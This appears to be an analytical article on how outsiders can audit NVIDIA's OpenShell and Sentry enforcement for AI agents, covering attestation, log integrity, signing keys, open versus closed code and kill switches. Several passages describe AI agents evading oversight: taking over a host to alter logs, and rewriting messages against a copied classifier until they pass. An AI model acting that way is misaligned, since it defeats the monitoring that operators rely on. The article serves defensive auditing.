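An OpenShell policy is a text file, but the file may not match the rules in force. The AI-generated summary in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends signed policies and a version-controlled record of what the operator intended. A signature shows who approved a policy, but rules approved later through the policy advisor may have widened the agent's access. An auditor should therefore get the live policy from the gateway and run the policy prover on it.

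The operator sets Sentry's rules, but NVIDIA hasn't made clear how an auditor could read back the rules that Tower and Flow are applying. A customer renting a server may not be allowed to inspect them at all. NVIDIA says BlueField Astra gives cloud providers "clearer audit trails", but the same design prevents tenants from seeing the network configuration. A tenant would have to rely on the provider's account or negotiate access for an auditor.

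According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's logs record every decision to allow or deny a request, with the destination, the program and the reason. Software on the host writes these logs, so an operator should copy them to another machine at once in case an agent takes over the host. Sentry's records have the advantage of originating on the card. HotHardware reported at launch that they were "tamper-proof", but in October NVIDIA described them as "tamper-evident", which is a more modest and believable claim.

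NVIDIA hasn't named the method, but a common one is a hash chain, in which the hash stored with each entry also depends on the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the new hash. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. But an attacker who controlled the card could recalculate the rest of the chain, and nobody would notice unless another machine had kept a copy of a later hash. If the card sent out its latest hash once an hour, the attacker could still rewrite up to an hour of records. An auditor should therefore ask where Sentry sends its hashes and how often.

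The table shows what an outsider can check. "Not established" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Check | OpenShell | Sentry and DOCA | BlueField firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Public, with its history | Envoy is public; not established for Sentry's own code | Not established |
| Match between source and shipped software | Package lists and build records; reproducible builds not established | Not established | NVIDIA's signature shows who approved the file, not which source produced it |
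| What is running now | The host can report it, but a compromised host could lie | Not established | Attestation documented for BlueField-3; not established for BlueField-4 |
| Policy in force | Readable, and the prover can check it | The operator sets it; how to read it back is not established | The card's administrator controls the settings; a cloud tenant may not see them |
| Logs | Every decision to allow or deny | Called tamper-evident; method not established | Not established |

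### Attestation, step by step

Attestation addresses the third check, what is running now. NVIDIA has documented it for BlueField-3, and the process works roughly as follows:

1. NVIDIA permanently stores a hash of its public key in the chip's fuses during manufacture. It also puts a certificate for the card in write-protected memory.
2. When the card starts, unchangeable code in the chip checks the public key against that hash, then uses the key to check the first piece of firmware. Each piece checks the next before running it. If a check fails, the card stops or enters a special state, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*.
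3. The card computes hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware and puts them in new certificates, as NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* explains.
4. The operator's checking program, called the verifier, asks the card for its measurements and sends a random number with the request.
5. The card signs the measurements together with the random number, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
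6. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, then compares the hashes with a list of known good values.

NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* describes a similar exchange of query and signed reply for the company's network switches.

In attestation, a verifier checks a hash of the card's firmware against a list NVIDIA supplies. A match shows that the card loaded firmware NVIDIA recognizes, but not that the firmware is sound, since firmware with an undiscovered bug would also pass. Attestation becomes more useful once somebody has found the bug, because the operator can then identify every card that still needs the update.

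An auditor who wants to connect the hash to readable code needs more. If *S* is the source code and B(*S*) is the file that compiling it produces, the auditor has to confirm that

H(B(*S*)) = H(*F*).

An auditor needs both public source code and a reproducible build to identify the right code to read. The auditor still has to read that code, which is most of the work.

Another limit is that the hashes in BlueField-3's certificates cover the hardware configuration and firmware, but NVIDIA doesn't list the card's Linux system or programs such as Argus and Tower among the things they cover. A card might therefore pass the check while running an outdated version of Tower. Sentry could have its own method for measuring these programs, and a buyer should ask to see it.

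NVIDIA's documents also leave it unclear when the feature became available. Version 4.0 of *BlueField-3 Measurements* says support will come "in a future release", while the certificate documentation gives April 2025 as the expected date for the reference values to become available. Asking for a live demonstration on a BlueField-4 would be quicker than reconciling the documents.

In NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, the example command for listing the parts that can be attested sends the administrator's password with certificate checking switched off. The card's signature would still protect the attestation, but an impostor on the management network could collect the password. Operators should keep certificate checking on in real use.

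### Who holds the signing keys

NVIDIA signs BlueField's manufacturer-installed software and firmware, and the hash in the fuses ties each card to NVIDIA's key. Anyone with the matching private key could make firmware that the cards would accept as genuine. If the firmware's source code were published, customers could find bugs and write fixes, but a secured card wouldn't start with the altered firmware until NVIDIA had signed it.

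The arrangement also keeps out firmware written by an intruder, but every customer depends on one company to protect the key. In 2022, hackers stole and leaked NVIDIA data that included two of its code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to make malware look like NVIDIA's software. The certificates were for Windows programs and wouldn't have worked on BlueField, but the theft shows how criminals can misuse a trusted company's signing credentials.

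Checking whether a card is genuine also depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA says in its documentation for switch systems that only the device holds its identity key, and that an NVIDIA certificate authority certifies that key. BlueField-3's factory certificates presumably work the same way. Customers can add their own certificates to a BlueField-3, which would let a company recognize the cards it bought without asking NVIDIA. But NVIDIA's firmware would still compute the hashes, so the company would have to trust NVIDIA to report honestly what the card had loaded.

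### What other companies let outsiders check

AWS had Nitro reviewed without publishing its code. In late 2022 it hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system's architecture, and NCC Group published a report the next year. The reviewers assessed specific claims, including that AWS employees cannot log in to a Nitro host or read customers' content there through an administrative interface. They found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims. AWS also put a commitment about employee access in its service terms, so customers could hold AWS to it.

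AWS paid for the review, and a sound design can still have bugs in its code. But the reviewers were named, and their claims were precise enough to be proved wrong. NVIDIA could commission the same kind of review for Sentry and keep its source code closed. Reviewers could then settle several open questions about Sentry, including where it gets an agent's identity and what happens when Tower crashes.

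Apple gives outsiders much more access to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Since 2024 it has published the software that runs on these servers, mostly as binaries, along with the source code of some security components. Researchers can run the software on a Mac and earn up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

Apple also records a fingerprint of each production version in a public log that it can add to but can't edit unnoticed. Before sending a request, a user's device asks the server for an attestation and stops if the server's software isn't in the log. If this works as described, Apple can't secretly use a special version for one person, because that person's device would reject it. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, and access to the software doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined it carefully. But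 the scheme shows that a company can make closed software much easier to check. If NVIDIA kept such a log, an operator could use only BlueField cards whose firmware was in it.

Caliptra and OpenTitan go further by publishing the circuit designs and firmware of the security hardware. Both are roots of trust, the small circuits that check a machine's first software and sign measurements of it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Google and partners including the non-profit company lowRISC have developed OpenTitan since 2019 as a complete chip that others can manufacture.

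An outside firm, NCC Group, used this access in 2023, when Microsoft hired it to assess version 0.9 of Caliptra. Early review is especially valuable for a root of trust because nobody can correct its permanent code after manufacture. NCC Group published its report, so chip buyers can read about the weaknesses it found and check the public code for fixes. With an open design, researchers could also plant flaws in a copy and count how many a team of reviewers finds, which closed firmware doesn't allow.

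A public circuit design can't prove that the factory built that circuit, since a customer can't compile a chip and compare it with the one in the server. A root of trust is also only a small part of a DPU. It isn't established whether BlueField-4 contains Caliptra, and a card that contains it could still run a closed Sentry on top. But NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, which suggests that the company accepts open design for at least some security hardware.

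### Open and closed code in practice

When NVIDIA donated OpenShell, it said this would let the community "build, inspect, and improve" security for agents, according to ITPro. The same argument for openness applies to Sentry. In its launch post, NVIDIA also compared agent safety to the browser sandbox that made it safe to visit unfamiliar websites. The sandbox code in Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome) and Firefox is public.

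The main security argument for keeping the enforcement layer closed is that attackers know less about it. This matters more now that AI agents can search code for flaws themselves. NVIDIA says that Sentry operates beyond an agent's "reach and knowledge", but an agent can learn about a closed program from a leaked copy, from the manuals, or by watching what gets blocked.

Secrecy probably helps a detector more than an enforcement layer. An agent with a copy of Sentry's AI classifier could rewrite a forbidden message until the classifier passed it. Knowing exactly how Flow matches addresses would help an agent very little, unless it found a bug, because Flow would still block packets to forbidden addresses. NVIDIA could therefore publish the code that blocks traffic while keeping the classifiers and each customer's rules private.

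The XZ Utils backdoor is the best-known recent case against relying on open code. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on most Linux systems. They became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden way to take control of certain servers. Reviewers didn't catch it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks after the first release because remote logins on his machine were taking half a second longer than they should.

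The public source code helped Freund work out the cause once he was suspicious, though publication alone had not kept the backdoor out. The case also shows why an auditor has to compare source with shipped software. Part of the backdoor was disguised as test data in the public repository, but the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, which most Linux distributors used. Rebuilding from that package would have reproduced the backdoor, so an auditor would have had to compare the package with the repository.

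Attackers exploited the same gap in SolarWinds' closed network management software in 2020. They altered the program while the company's build system was compiling it, and SolarWinds signed the result. About 18,000 customers installed the update. Auditing the stored source code or checking the signature would not have revealed the change. If the build had been reproducible, compiling the program on a separate machine and comparing the two copies could have exposed it.

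Juniper's firewalls are a closer parallel to Sentry, because they were closed devices that customers used to enforce network rules. In December 2015, Juniper announced that its own code review had found unauthorized code in the firewalls' operating system. The code included a secret password that gave administrator access, and it had been in released versions for more than two years. Researchers at the Dutch company Fox-IT found the password within hours of starting work on the software, without access to the source code. Keeping the source code closed had delayed outsiders from finding the password, but it did little to stop them once they knew to look.

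Detection times of five weeks and two years do not show that open code is safer, because the XZ backdoor was found largely by luck, through a slow login. The Heartbleed bug went undetected for about two years in OpenSSL, a public encryption library that much of the web relied on. These cases are evidence against treating open or closed code as safe without the other checks.

The second argument for closure, that one company can control fixes better, is reasonable but easily overstated. A single supplier can prepare an update before attackers hear of the flaw and send the same version to everyone. But open projects can also handle reports privately, and Linux distributors began withdrawing the compromised versions of XZ the day Freund published his findings. The speed of a fix depends more on who maintains the software than on whether its code is open. With signed firmware, customers would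 depend on NVIDIA for the fix in either case.

### Who holds the switch

Someone who can command a DPU can cut off the server behind it, even if the server's agents are behaving well. China's internet regulator raised a similar concern about NVIDIA's GPUs before Sentry existed. On 31 July 2025, the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

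NVIDIA denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a disabling mechanism built into the hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He rejected comparisons with the remote-wipe feature on a phone, because that is optional software that the user controls.

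Sentry doesn't contradict this statement if it works as NVIDIA describes, because the operator chooses to run it and, as Hardwareluxx notes, sets the rules. But the statement was about GPUs, and it isn't evidence that BlueField's firmware has no hidden switch. NVIDIA would have had strong commercial reasons to deny such a switch in any of its chips, even if one existed.

An operator's switch uses credentials that the operator issued and can cancel. The operator knows the switch exists and can test or disable it. A vendor's switch would respond to a key that the operator doesn't have, perhaps without leaving a record. A state could use the vendor's switch by ordering the vendor to act or by stealing the key. The command could be identical in all of these cases, so an operator who captured it might not learn who ordered it.

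Some arrangements fall between these. On a rented server with BlueField Astra, the cloud provider controls the DPU, so the tenant's agents depend on a switch that the tenant can't control or inspect. A company can also share control of its own switch with a supplier, as with the ServiceNow integration that Help Net Security describes. Anyone who broke into the company's ServiceNow account might be able to revoke access for all of the company's agents.

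An outsider testing closed firmware could confirm that the operator's switch works, but couldn't prove that no other switch exists. Suppose a hidden switch responds to a secret 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it. Disconnecting the card's management port from the internet would block commands sent that way, but the trigger could also arrive in ordinary traffic, or the switch could be set to activate on a certain date.

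Researchers can learn more by reverse-engineering the firmware, if it isn't encrypted. They might find an undocumented command or a list of the keys that the card accepts. But they might not recognize a vendor's switch, because the normal update mechanism can serve as one. NVIDIA could sign an update that makes the card refuse all traffic, and the same code that installs security fixes would install it. Publishing that code would let reviewers see who can start an update, but not what a future update will contain.

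The operator's best protection is to control when updates are installed. A buyer can ask NVIDIA to state in the contract that no BlueField card will accept new firmware or a shutdown command without the operator's approval. Testers can check part of that promise by putting a card on an isolated network, setting its clock forward by several years, and recording any connection attempts.
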